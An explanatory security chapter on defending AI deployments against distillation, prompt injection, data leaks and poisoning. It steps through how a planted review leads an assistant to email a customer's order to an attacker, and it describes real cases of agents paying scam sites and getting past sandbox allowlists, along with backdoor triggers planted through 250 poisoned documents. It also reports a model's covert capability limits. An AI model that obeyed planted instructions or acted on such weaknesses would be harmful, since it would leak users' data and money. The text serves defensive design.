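Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can do it without permission by sending a model large numbers of requests and training its own model on the answers. Some rivals also have the teacher grade the student's work and train the student on the grades.

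In February 2026, Anthropic attributed three distillation campaigns against Claude to Chinese companies. DeepSeek accounted for more than 150,000 exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and MiniMax for 13 million, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had conducted nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). By September it was reporting five campaigns with nearly 200 million exchanges, 151 million of which it attributed to Alibaba (Begeek, *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude*, 2026). Google has reported a campaign of over 100,000 requests against its Gemini model (The Decoder, *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*).

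Providers look at how accounts behave to detect people copying a model, because a single request isn't enough to identify them. Many people ask a chatbot for a careful analysis of some data, but they don't send tens of thousands of variations on the same request from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. In a joint advisory on copying by Chinese companies, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) tell model providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for use out of proportion to the subscription.

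Limits on each account give only limited protection against copying. The figures for the Qwen lab average 1,160 exchanges per account, or about 19 a day if spread evenly over two months, and a keen individual user could send as many. Some copiers also buy access from resellers, one of which managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copiers' requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

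Providers have responded by banning whole networks of linked accounts. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that OpenAI bans thousands of these accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others. Even if the bans don't stop the copying, attackers have to spend time and money replacing the accounts.

Rescorla doubts that providers can block all of it. He compares the more than 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot with the more than 2 billion queries a day that OpenAI was reportedly serving in 2025. Moonshot's total would be less than 0.2 per cent of one day's queries. Even Alibaba's 151 million, if spread over 100 days, would be less than 0.1 per cent of OpenAI's daily traffic. Because the comparison uses OpenAI's traffic, the campaigns may have made up a larger share of Anthropic's own. Anthropic also found these campaigns, so a small share can be detected,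 but the published totals leave out any campaign that nobody detected.

### Hiding the reasoning

A provider can also make each answer less useful for training. Many models work through a problem in text before they answer, and providers often show users only a summary of this reasoning. According to 新智元, OpenAI tested the effect by training copies of one student model on either a teacher model's exact reasoning or the summaries and final answers. The copies trained on the exact reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests.

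Copiers have tried to get the full text of a model's hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation that began by early July 2026. The operators manipulated the model into reproducing reasoning that was supposed to stay hidden, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company offered no hard evidence for this.

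By November, OpenAI had made such extraction much harder. In its internal tests, the average success rate fell from 54.0 per cent against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). At these rates, somebody who wanted 100,000 pieces of reasoning would need

100,000 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 185,000 requests before, and

100,000 ÷ 0.002 = 50 million requests after.

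OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes protecting individual answers and detecting copying campaigns as defences that reinforce each other. Copiers who have to send more requests spend more and are easier to notice. OpenAI will save less if copiers find a technique that its tests didn't include.

### Should a provider secretly give worse answers?

The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, so that the copied data is less useful. A refusal would alert the copier, but slightly worse answers may go unnoticed and spoil the model trained on them.

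Anthropic had already tried something similar with Fable 5. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the model's technical documentation on measures that made it less effective at helping to build advanced language models. Users would not be notified. Researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that within two days of the launch, Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the limits visible.

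The objection is strong because every detector makes mistakes. An honest user who gets a refusal can appeal or go elsewhere, but one who gets a secretly weakened answer may rely on it. Other customers also have reason to wonder whether their answers have been weakened. A provider that wants to secretly alter answers should at least limit this to accounts with strong evidence of misuse, and a visible ban would usually be enough for those accounts.

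### Is copying theft?

In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) objects to calling distillation theft. The copier never obtains the model's weights or code, and anyone with an account can get ordinary answers, so he thinks claims based on copyright or trade secrets would mostly fail. He recommends that governments act against people who use false identities or evade bans, which may already be illegal. He also worries that new property rights in a model's answers would protect large AI companies from legitimate competition.

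In July 2026, Sokhansanj conceded that the legal case would be different if copiers could obtain hidden reasoning, but he saw no evidence that they had. Two months later, OpenAI reported an operation aimed at obtaining it. His advice to concentrate on fraudulent access still applies, because the operators needed accounts.

The other dispute is about how much copying contributes to a rival's models. The three US agencies call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, which they infer partly from the scale of the copying. Sokhansanj replies that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges in Anthropic's February report, yet makes some of China's strongest models. Some details in the agencies' advisory also need care, because it dates DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of copied models includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025.

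How much ability a model gains from copying another matters for safety as well as for business. Anthropic argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If copying adds a lot of ability, it also spreads dangerous abilities without the refusals.

An attacker who steals the weights has the model itself, rather than the imitation that distillation produces. Rescorla treats this as conventional hacking, because the weights are a confidential file on a computer connected to the internet. Chat filters don't help against this kind of theft, and the defences are conventional too: limiting access to a few people, requiring strong logins, and setting alarms for large outgoing transfers.

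### Keeping secrets where the model can't reveal them

A user may also try to extract information from the system. The system prompt is the easiest target because the model processes it in every conversation, and OWASP tells developers not to treat it as secret. A filter could block replies that repeat the prompt word for word, but the model could still reveal the same facts in a paraphrase or another language. Rescorla adds that an attacker has to succeed only once, and that the system prompts of many popular products are already public. If the shop's prompt contained a staff discount code, one leak would give it to everybody. The code belongs in the checkout software, which can check whether the buyer works for the shop.

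Models can also reveal their training data. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, and if a passage appears many times or is very distinctive, the model may learn to reproduce it. Suppose the shop fine-tunes its assistant on old conversations, one of which contains the four-digit code for a customer's gate. A model that never saw the code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it. If the model has memorised it well enough to give each correct digit a probability of 95 per cent, the chance of producing the whole code when a conversation leads there is

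0.95⁴ ≈ 81%

A model's weights have no access controls for individual facts, so anyone who can chat with the shop's assistant might extract a code it memorised from an old conversation. Deleting the conversation doesn't remove the code from the model, and the shop might have to retrain from an earlier version. It is much safer to remove personal details before training, along with repeated passages, which are the most likely to be memorised. Facts about customers should stay in a database that the assistant queries when it needs them.

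That database needs its own protection, since one path on the shop's map led from the chat box to another customer's order. In a weak design, the model has a tool that can look up any order, and only an instruction in the prompt limits customers to their own. A hostile user who gets the model to ignore that instruction can see other people's orders. In a stronger design, the order software takes the customer's identity from the login and returns only that customer's orders. A user might still get the model to request another customer's order, but the software would not return it. The same rule should cover saved conversations and any memory the assistant keeps.

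### Limits on use and spending

Some users want free computing. They might use the shop's assistant as a general chatbot for homework, or send automated requests to run up the shop's bill. If each reply costs the shop 2 cents and an ordinary conversation has five replies, the normal cost of 100,000 conversations a month is $10,000, or about $333 a day.

One program that sends a message every second would add $1,728 a day to the shop's bill. A limit of 30 messages an hour for each visitor would reduce this to $14.40. But an attacker who can pose as 1,000 visitors could still cost the shop $600 an hour, so the shop also needs a limit on its total spending.

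If the shop caps total spending at $600 a day, the same attacker can use up the budget in an hour, and the assistant will stop answering everyone. The shop could reserve half the budget for logged-in customers who have ordered before. When the other half runs out, other visitors could get a page of common questions instead of the assistant.

Besides limiting the number of messages, the shop should limit the length of each message and reply and the number of tool calls per request, because one message can contain a whole book or set off a long chain of tool calls. These limits also protect the shop from accidents, such as an assistant that keeps repeating a failed lookup.

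### Models that anyone can download

A provider can apply filters, rate limits and bans only to people who use its servers. Anyone with suitable computers can download an open-weight model and run it without the maker's filters, and the maker can't take back the published weights. Users can also undo the refusal training with further fine-tuning. Rescorla describes this as fairly straightforward with current models and says they lose little ability. Altered versions of popular models are already widely available.

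Controls on hosted models withhold only the capabilities that the best open-weight models lack. In July 2026, Rescorla estimated that the best Chinese models, which include the best open-weight ones, had historically lagged by about six months to a year, though by some measurements recent ones were already competitive on certain tasks. A safeguard on a new hosted model may therefore delay a well-funded attacker by months. That delay can still be valuable if software makers use it to fix flaws that the model can find.

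In the case of the Amazon bypass, other models, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot's open-weight family, could find the same vulnerabilities. Blocking that behaviour in Fable 5 so kept little from attackers, while it caused more false alarms for ordinary programmers. A provider should save its strictest controls for abilities that people can't get elsewhere.

Controls on hosted models work better against people with little skill or patience. Someone who would make an explicit image of a classmate by typing a sentence into a popular app may not bother to install and run another model if the app refuses. Refusals by popular apps could therefore prevent many of these images, though not all.

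Rescorla argues that society must also reduce the damage from misuse, since determined attackers will have capable models anyway. This could mean faster repair of vulnerable software, checks on buyers of dangerous materials and quick removal of explicit fakes.

A deployer that chooses an open-weight model takes on more of this work. If the shop ran one on its own computers, its customers' messages would stay there, but no provider would filter requests or watch for suspicious accounts. The shop would have to add those controls itself and include their cost when comparing the price with that of a hosted model.

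## Defending against hostile content the AI reads

Prompt injection comes from outside the conversation, through a product review, an email or a web page that the model reads while it works for its user. When an injection succeeds against a shop's assistant, the shop has failed both to protect the assistant from an outsider and to keep it from harming the customer it was supposed to help.

### From a product review to a leaked order

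Suppose the shop's assistant can read reviews, look up orders and send email.

1. An attacker buys a kettle and reviews it. Part of the review is addressed to the assistant instead of other shoppers.
2. A week later, a customer logs in and asks whether the kettle is quiet. The shop's software finds some relevant reviews, including the planted one, and pastes them into the prompt.
3. The model processes the shop's rules, the customer's question and the reviews as one stream of text. It produces a request for her latest order, which she never asked about.
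4. The order software checks her login. She is entitled to see the order, so the software returns it, with her name and address.
5. The model requests an email to the attacker that contains the order, and the mail software sends it.
6. The model tells the customer that most reviewers find the kettle quiet.

The login check stops hostile users from accessing other people's orders. It worked correctly here but didn't help, because the assistant was acting for the customer and had her access rights. Two other protections failed. The model followed a stranger's instructions, and the mail software allowed email to any address.

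The attacker didn't have to pick a victim either. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, gives the example of an attacker who sends an email with hidden instructions to a thousand inboxes. If the attack works, it compromises every agent that summarises the email. Likewise, the kettle review takes the same effort to write whether ten customers ask about the kettle or ten thousand.

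### Why prompt injection may be permanent

The independent researcher Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, as VentureBeat notes. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form, in which the attacker never uses the system directly.

David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares the problem to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer rights tricks into using its rights for them. Programmers can normally fix a confused deputy by making it check what the requester is allowed to do. A language model can't do this reliably because it has no dependable way to identify which part of its prompt a request came from. David C therefore calls it "inherently confusable" and advises teams to make attacks rarer and less damaging instead of waiting for a complete fix. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk,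 a language model may be unsuitable for it.

The article also warns that companies are now adding language models to most of their software much as they once added databases. Attacks on databases through web forms peaked around 2010, when databases were already a core part of many websites, and it took a decade of break-ins and leaks to produce better defaults.

Some researchers have tried to build the missing separation between instructions and data into the model, as ASIDE does by rotating the embeddings of data tokens, but so far this only makes attacks rarer. Recent test results challenge the argument more seriously. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and suggests the model may have solved prompt injection in browsers.

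Zero successes in 129 is an excellent result, but it is compatible with a small failure rate. If 2.3 per cent of such attacks worked, a test of this size would still have a 5 per cent chance of finding none:

0.977¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05

The calculation also covers only attacks like the ones in the test. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against the same model 2.0 per cent of the time after 15 attempts. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

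David C claims that nobody can guarantee an attack success rate of zero. A low rate is consistent with that claim, but it does change which uses are reasonable. A 2 per cent chance that a planted review gets the assistant to recommend the wrong kettle is tolerable, but a 2 per cent chance that it gets the assistant to send a customer's address to a stranger is too high, especially if thousands of customers encounter the same review.

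### What attackers have tried so far

In mid-2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described a website that posed as documentation for programming software. The site asked human visitors to pay for a licence key, and hidden parts of the page contained instructions for AI agents to buy the key for $3 or send a small sum in cryptocurrency. The key was fake. The attacker had filled the page with search terms to help agents find the page, and had ten software projects online that led to similar sites.

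Zscaler, a security company, built an agent with a web browser and a payment tool, then sent it to the site with no spending limit and no real money. It ran the test with 26 models, and four paid: two versions of Meta's Llama 3, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* adds that the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but none for the amount the site requested. There is therefore no evidence that the site tricked any agent outside the laboratory.

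A second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It used hidden text to instruct AI systems to treat its address as the official one and rank it first. An agent that followed these instructions could have sent its user to the fake site.

Such attacks seem to have been fairly uncommon on the open web earlier in the year. Google searched a large public archive of web pages and found only a few planted instructions meant to make an AI send out data. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's conclusion that attackers had not yet used the more advanced published techniques at scale. The study left out social media, where strangers can plant text even more easily.

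Hostile content can also come from a company the user already trusts. In the week of November 30, 2026, a Chinese developer was using an AI agent with Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. After about an hour, some ordinary queries began to return instructions for the agent instead of results. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the instructions were to send back the computer's login name and internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's own task, instructions and tools, none of which was needed to answer the queries.

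Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the instructions and described them as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse. It said the developer's agent had made too many requests, but in the developer's tests a single request triggered the instructions if it carried the tool's exact identifier. The company promised to stop returning countermeasures as prompts. The developer supplied no data, and The Hacker News found no evidence that any other user's agent had supplied any.

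The developer had also checked that the response came over a certified connection to Alibaba Cloud. A certificate proves who sent a response, but not that its instructions are safe to follow. The shop should therefore treat results from its delivery company's tracking service as data too, however long it has worked with that company.

Attacks on an agent's memory are less well documented outside research. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within about ten days in July, one of them by poisoning memory. Memory poisoning is dangerous because the harm can come long after the attack. In Chu's hypothetical example, a help-desk agent stores a false refund rule and applies it six weeks later.

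| Case | What the attacker wanted | Type of evidence | Known victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake software documentation | Small payments | Live websites; four of 26 models paid in a test | None |
| Fake DeBank site | A recommendation for the fake address | Live website; two of 26 models misjudged it in a test | None |
| Alibaba Cloud's responses | Details of the user's computer and agent | Live responses, which the company confirmed | None |
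| Poisoned memory | Influence over later sessions | Researchers' demonstration | None |

The last column is less reassuring than it looks. In the kettle example, the customer gets a helpful answer and has no reason to complain, so the shop would discover the leak only by checking its outgoing mail. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites an IBM figure of $5.89 million for the average cost of a breach through prompt injection. An average implies real losses, but it doesn't identify the victims.

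### Training models to rank instructions

Model providers can train a model to rank sources of instructions by authority. The provider's rules come first, then the deployer's system prompt, then the user's requests. Text from a tool, web page or document has no authority. During training, the provider shows the model many conflicts between these sources and rewards it for following the one with more authority. When the model reads the planted review, it should treat the instructions as part of what the reviewer wrote and keep answering the question.

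Companies publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Cross reports OpenAI's scores as the share of attacks resisted, and the table converts them to the share that succeeded. The figures for Claude are from Gray Swan's test, as reported by The Decoder.

| Model | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Direct, in the user's own message | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect, in content the model reads | 2.87% |
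| Claude Opus 4.8 | Indirect, after 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Indirect, after 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Indirect, after 15 attempts | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |

The table shows that indirect attacks are much harder to stop than direct ones. In 10,000 attempts of each kind on GPT-6 Sol, about 287 indirect attacks would succeed, compared with one direct attack. A buyer who saw only the direct score would greatly underestimate the risk of using an assistant that reads email from other people. The table can't show which company's models are safer, because OpenAI and Gray Swan used different tests.

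Newer Claude models have continued to improve, though not uniformly. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 as its most robust model so far on the external test of indirect attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. It also warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

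The safeguards against hostile users can complicate these results because Fable 5.1, like Fable 5, hands blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Attacks on Opus 4.8 had the highest success rate in Gray Swan's test, so the fallback can pass hostile content to a model that resists it less well. Anthropic sensibly includes the fallback when it measures prompt injection.

An average success rate can also mislead a deployer about its own risk. If 2 per cent of a varied set of planted reviews work, a few may work on almost every customer and the rest on almost none. An attacker can find out which kind they have written by asking the assistant on the shop's website about the product, and may replace the reviews that fail before other customers see them.

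Ranking causes problems when the instructions in a document are the ones the user wants the model to follow. A customer might paste in a manufacturer's email and ask for help with its repair steps. An assistant that distrusts every instruction in a document would be useless here, but following them all would make it easy to attack. The customer's request gives the repair steps some authority, but that authority shouldn't extend to a line in the email about refunds.

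Training also leaves some risk for agents that work on long, complicated tasks. *FrontierBreach*, a test by the AI security company PromptArmor, uses business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. It reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has an interest in finding weaknesses, but its result is consistent with the providers' own figures, which are low but mostly above zero.

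### Detecting hostile text

A filter can scan for planted instructions before the text reaches the model. Attackers can get past a list of suspicious phrases by rewording their instructions, so the filter needs to be a classifier trained on examples of attacks.

Even a good classifier has trouble telling an attack from a description of one. When Google searched the web for planted instructions, false alarms overwhelmed its early experiments. Many of the passages it found came from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection.

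How much a false alarm matters depends on what the shop does with flagged content. Suppose the shop receives 5,000 reviews a month, five of them hostile, and its classifier catches 80 per cent of hostile reviews and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It would flag four hostile reviews and about 50 harmless ones. The shop can leave all 54 on the product pages but hide them from the assistant, which still has more than 4,900 reviews to draw on. A false alarm matters more with incoming email, because a member of staff has to answer the message instead.

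Some evidence suggests that filtering works in systems with several agents. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Nandy (2026) tested a six-agent system meant to resemble commercial ones. Attacks through tool results succeeded 43 per cent of the time. Cleaning each agent's inputs and outputs cut indirect injection by 78 per cent, which would leave a success rate of about 9 per cent. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who could try ten times might still expect to succeed about once.

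Removing text that a human reader couldn't see takes less work than classifying it. The fake documentation site hid its instructions outside the visible page and in data meant for search engines. A browser tool that passed on only the visible text would have removed these instructions, but also useful hidden data such as image descriptions. An attacker can respond by putting the instructions in visible text, where a person might notice them.

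Attacks can also show up in what the model does. David C notes that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so failed tool calls may be an early sign. If a question about a kettle leads the model to request an order and the software refuses, the shop should find out which reviews were in the prompt. This works only if the software was set up to refuse such requests.

### Keeping untrusted text, private data and outward channels apart

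The leak in the kettle example needed three things in the same conversation: a stranger's text, the customer's order and a way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) describes a related rule from Meta, the "Rule of Two", which allows an agent to have at most two of the three in one session unless a human approves its actions.

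The shop can follow the rule by splitting its assistant into separate jobs:

| Job | Strangers' text | Private data | Outward channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about products | Reviews | None | None except the reply |
| Questions about orders | None | The customer's own orders | Email to the address on the order |
| Customer service inbox | Incoming emails | The sender's orders | None until staff approve a draft |

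The same model can do all three jobs, as long as the surrounding software gives each job different tools and a fresh prompt. The planted review can still influence the answer about the kettle, but the prompt contains no order and the model has no tool to fetch one. The chat window also must not load images or links automatically, because data in the reply could leak through them.

The main drawback is that some useful requests need both jobs. A customer might ask whether other buyers have complained about the kettle she ordered last week. The order job can find the product number, and ordinary software can pass it to the product job. The product job's answer then goes straight to her screen. If it went back to the order job's model first, the stranger's text would again be in the same prompt as her address.

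David C recommends a simpler version that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from somebody, its privileges drop to that person's. A reviewer can't look up orders or issue refunds, so an assistant that has just read a review can't either. The software only has to keep track of the least trusted author in the prompt. The rule severely limits an email assistant. After reading a stranger's email, it can't forward the user's messages, which may be the reason the user wanted an assistant.

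Memory can undo the separation. If the assistant saves a note while a review is in its prompt, and a later conversation about an order loads that note, the attacker's text reaches that conversation. The shop could store the source of each note and restrict the assistant's tools whenever it loads one from an untrusted source. Preventing the assistant from saving anything after it reads strangers' text would be safer still, but the assistant would then forget some harmless preferences.

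Separation also isn't a complete defence, because some attacks need only two of the three. Poireault reports that Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to OWASP, told a conference in June 2026 that research had already demonstrated such attacks. The fake documentation site needed no private data, only an agent that could read the page and pay. A review that triggers a refund works the same way. A team that applies the Rule of Two should therefore count spending money or changing records as an outward channel, even if no information leaves the system.

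### Fixing the plan before the model reads anything

Separate jobs work for requests that the shop can foresee. A design called CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, handles more varied requests by settling the sequence of actions before any model reads untrusted text. Suppose a customer asks for an email with her delivery date and a summary of the kettle's reviews:

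1. One model sees her request but not the reviews. It writes a short program that looks up the order, fetches the reviews, gets a summary and emails the result to the address on her account.
2. Another model, which has no tools, reads the reviews and returns a summary.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It labels each piece of data with its source and with who is allowed to receive it.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against the shop's rules, one of which is that order details may go only to the customer who placed the order.

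If a review contains an instruction to email somebody else, the instruction has no effect, because the only model that reads the review can't add a step to the program. The review's text can only be used as a value in the program, as in a parameterised query. CaMeL enforces this separation of instructions from data in software outside the model, though David C may be right that it can't exist inside today's models.

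The values that fill the spaces still need protection. If the program emails a supplier at whatever address appears in the supplier's last message, an attacker who forges that message can choose the address. The program would then run as planned but send the data to the wrong person. The labels are meant to prevent this by letting the software detect that the address came from an untrusted message and refuse to send anything private to it.

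Peters-Gill and colleagues have extended the design to systems in which one agent passes work to another. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded in one test. In a different test, the agents completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks on average than they did with safeguards on each agent separately. If 20,000 of the shop's monthly conversations needed several steps, that drop would mean 640 more failures a month. The drop compared with a system that has no safeguards could be different.

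The design suits tasks where the request determines the steps, but not an inbox where the task is to read each email and do whatever the sender reasonably asks, because nobody can write the program before reading the email. The shop could write a few fixed programs, such as one for returns and one for late parcels, and let the model choose among them. An attacker could then trigger the wrong program but not create a new one. The shop also has to write the rules about who may receive what, and a mistake in those rules would allow a leak even if the rest of the design worked.

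### Limits that hold when the model is fooled

The remaining controls limit what an attack can do once it has succeeded. The most dependable is least privilege, which means giving each component only the access its task needs. In Nandy's experiment, six agents had system prompts with instructions to stay within their roles, but four still exceeded their permissions in at least one way. When the software gave each agent only the tools for its role, attackers could no longer gain extra privileges through another agent.

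Nandy combined this with three other defences: cleaning text between agents, signing messages so that agents could verify the sender, and watching for unusual communication. Together they reduced the overall success rate of attacks from 31.2 to 4.2 per cent. Signing messages alone cut injection between agents by 91 per cent, but a signature can't show whether an attacker had already manipulated the sender. The figures come from a single test system, so results may differ on others.

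A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the agent can reach only certain files and network addresses. It protects everything outside it as long as the agent can't change its boundaries. According to Poireault, Fogel described attacks in which the agent's own output redefined the sandbox. The sandbox's settings should therefore be stored where the agent can't write to them.

Sandboxes often allow connections only to a list of approved destinations. VentureBeat describes how the security company PromptArmor got around such a list in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with files on the user's computer. The researchers planted a document with hidden instructions in a folder of confidential files. The agent then sent private data out through Anthropic's own service address, which the sandbox had to allow. The attack worked against Claude Haiku and against Claude Opus 4.5, then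 Anthropic's most capable model. It was a demonstration, with no known victim.

The list failed because it approved the address of a large online service. Many people have accounts there, so approving the address doesn't determine who receives the data. The shop would make the same mistake if it approved its email provider instead of individual recipients. Lists of approved commands have a similar weakness. Fogel said these lists made some attacks easier, because the agent already had permission to run every command the attacker needed.

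Human confirmation can catch an action that all the automatic limits allow. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that a person should approve every financial transaction an agent makes. He suspects that the scam sites asked for only $1 to $5 to stay within agents' usual spending limits and avoid alarming anyone. A rule requiring approval only for payments above $20 would let all of these through, and an attacker who took $3 from each of 1,000 agents would collect $3,000.

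Asking a person to confirm an action protects them only if they can judge the request. Willison, quoted in VentureBeat, objects that it isn't fair to tell ordinary users to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Almost everyone will say yes to a vague question about whether the assistant may continue. The confirmation should instead show the exact recipient, amount and data. Ordinary software should fill these in from the pending action, because the attacker's text could influence a description written by the model.

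People who get frequent approval requests also learn to approve them without reading. Suppose the shop's assistant prepares 3,000 refunds a month and an employee spends one minute reviewing each, for a total of 50 hours. If only 300 of them come from conversations that included a stranger's text, the shop could review those in five hours and let the refund software's fixed limits cover the rest. The employee would have more time for each case and a better reason to look closely.

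Attackers can also target the confirmation button, so a system that asks for human approval has to check that a human gave it. The security firm Manifold found that other browser extensions could forge the click that starts one of nine built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. A hostile extension could use this to make the assistant read the user's email, documents and calendar. Constantin reports that Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, and as critical for users who had turned on a mode that lets the assistant act without asking. The attack wasn't prompt injection, because it forged a click rather than text.

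### When the harm is the answer itself

None of these limits can stop a planted review from changing what the assistant tells customers. Rescorla points out that designs like CaMeL can block harmful actions but not an instruction to give a good review. In 2025, a researcher found hidden instructions in 18 scientific papers, aimed at AI systems that might review them. It is unclear whether the instructions influenced any decisions, but a reviewing assistant would have been just as exposed without tools or private data, because the instructions were meant to change its opinion of the paper.

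Giving a model a trusted source for comparison can help it recognize a fake site. In Zscaler's test of the fake DeBank site, none of the 26 models accepted the fake when the prompt included the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 judged the fake legitimate when it appeared among other web pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when it appeared alone. An agent that helps people log in to financial services should take the official addresses from a list its owner maintains, not from search results.

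The shop has no official answer to whether a kettle is quiet, but it can limit how much one reviewer influences the summary. If the model reads 200 reviews in one prompt, a single planted review can change how it describes all of them. The software could instead send each review to the model in a separate prompt, ask only whether the reviewer called the kettle quiet, called it loud or didn't mention noise, and count the results itself. A hostile review could then change only one of the 200 results. An attacker would need dozens of reviews to change the answer noticeably, at the price of a kettle each.

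This takes 200 short requests to the model instead of one long one, though the shop can save the results and reuse them for every customer. Counts also leave out details, such as the kettle being quiet until it starts to boil. The shop could add a few quotations from real reviews, with names and links, so that customers can tell other shoppers' words from the shop's.

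## Checking the model, data, tools and suppliers

A planted review affects the shop's assistant only when a customer asks about that product. An attacker who tampers with the model, its training data or one of its tools can affect every conversation, perhaps months later. Filters on the chat box and the reviews won't help, because they check what goes into the model, not the model itself or the software around it. *Same same but also different* (Chuvakin, 2025) describes AI supply chains as more intricate and opaque than those of ordinary software. The shop may not know whose text trained its model or whose computers run it.

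### Planting text in the training data

Language models learn from enormous collections of web pages, which anyone can publish. Data poisoning means planting material in training data to change how the trained model behaves. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, giving the larger models proportionally more text. They added documents to this text that linked a trigger phrase to gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

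About 250 documents were enough at all four sizes, while 100 were not reliably enough at any. The 250 documents contained roughly 420,000 tokens, so their share of the training data was

smallest model: 420,000 ÷ 12 billion ≈ 0.0035%

largest model: 420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

The poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of more than 20, but the attack worked about as well. An attacker can write 250 web pages in an afternoon, though getting them into a particular company's training data is harder.

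The researchers chose gibberish because it is harmless and easy to measure. It is also a very simple behaviour, so the result doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model write insecure code or approve false refunds. The largest model tested was also small by current standards, and a commercial model goes through much more training afterwards, which may weaken the effect of the planted documents. But a separate experiment in the same paper supports the result. When the researchers poisoned the fine-tuning data of existing models so that a trigger made them comply with harmful requests, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

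The shop would run a similar risk if it fine-tuned its assistant on old conversations, because customers write half of each one. A customer who chatted with it eight or nine times a day could contribute 250 conversations in a month. That might not be enough to change the model, but the shop should still treat its logs as an entry point if it trains on them.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a hidden behaviour of this kind. SC Media describes PoisonGPT, a tampered model that passed benchmarks and gave false information only in response to specific prompts. A tester who doesn't know the trigger has to guess it. If the trigger is three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and trying them all at a thousand per second would take over 30 years.

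### Model files that run code

A model file should contain only numbers, but pickle, a common format for saving Python data, also stores instructions for rebuilding the data. The program that opens the file carries out those instructions. An attacker can add others, so loading a downloaded model may give the attacker control of the computer before anyone can test the model's answers.

A safer format, safetensors, stores only the weights and a description of their layout, with no instructions to run. PyTorch, widely used software for building and running models, has a setting that is supposed to load only the weights from older files. *Last Week in AI Security* (2026) lists a flaw, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, that let attackers bypass this setting. Even teams that used the setting needed to update to PyTorch 2.6, which fixed the flaw.

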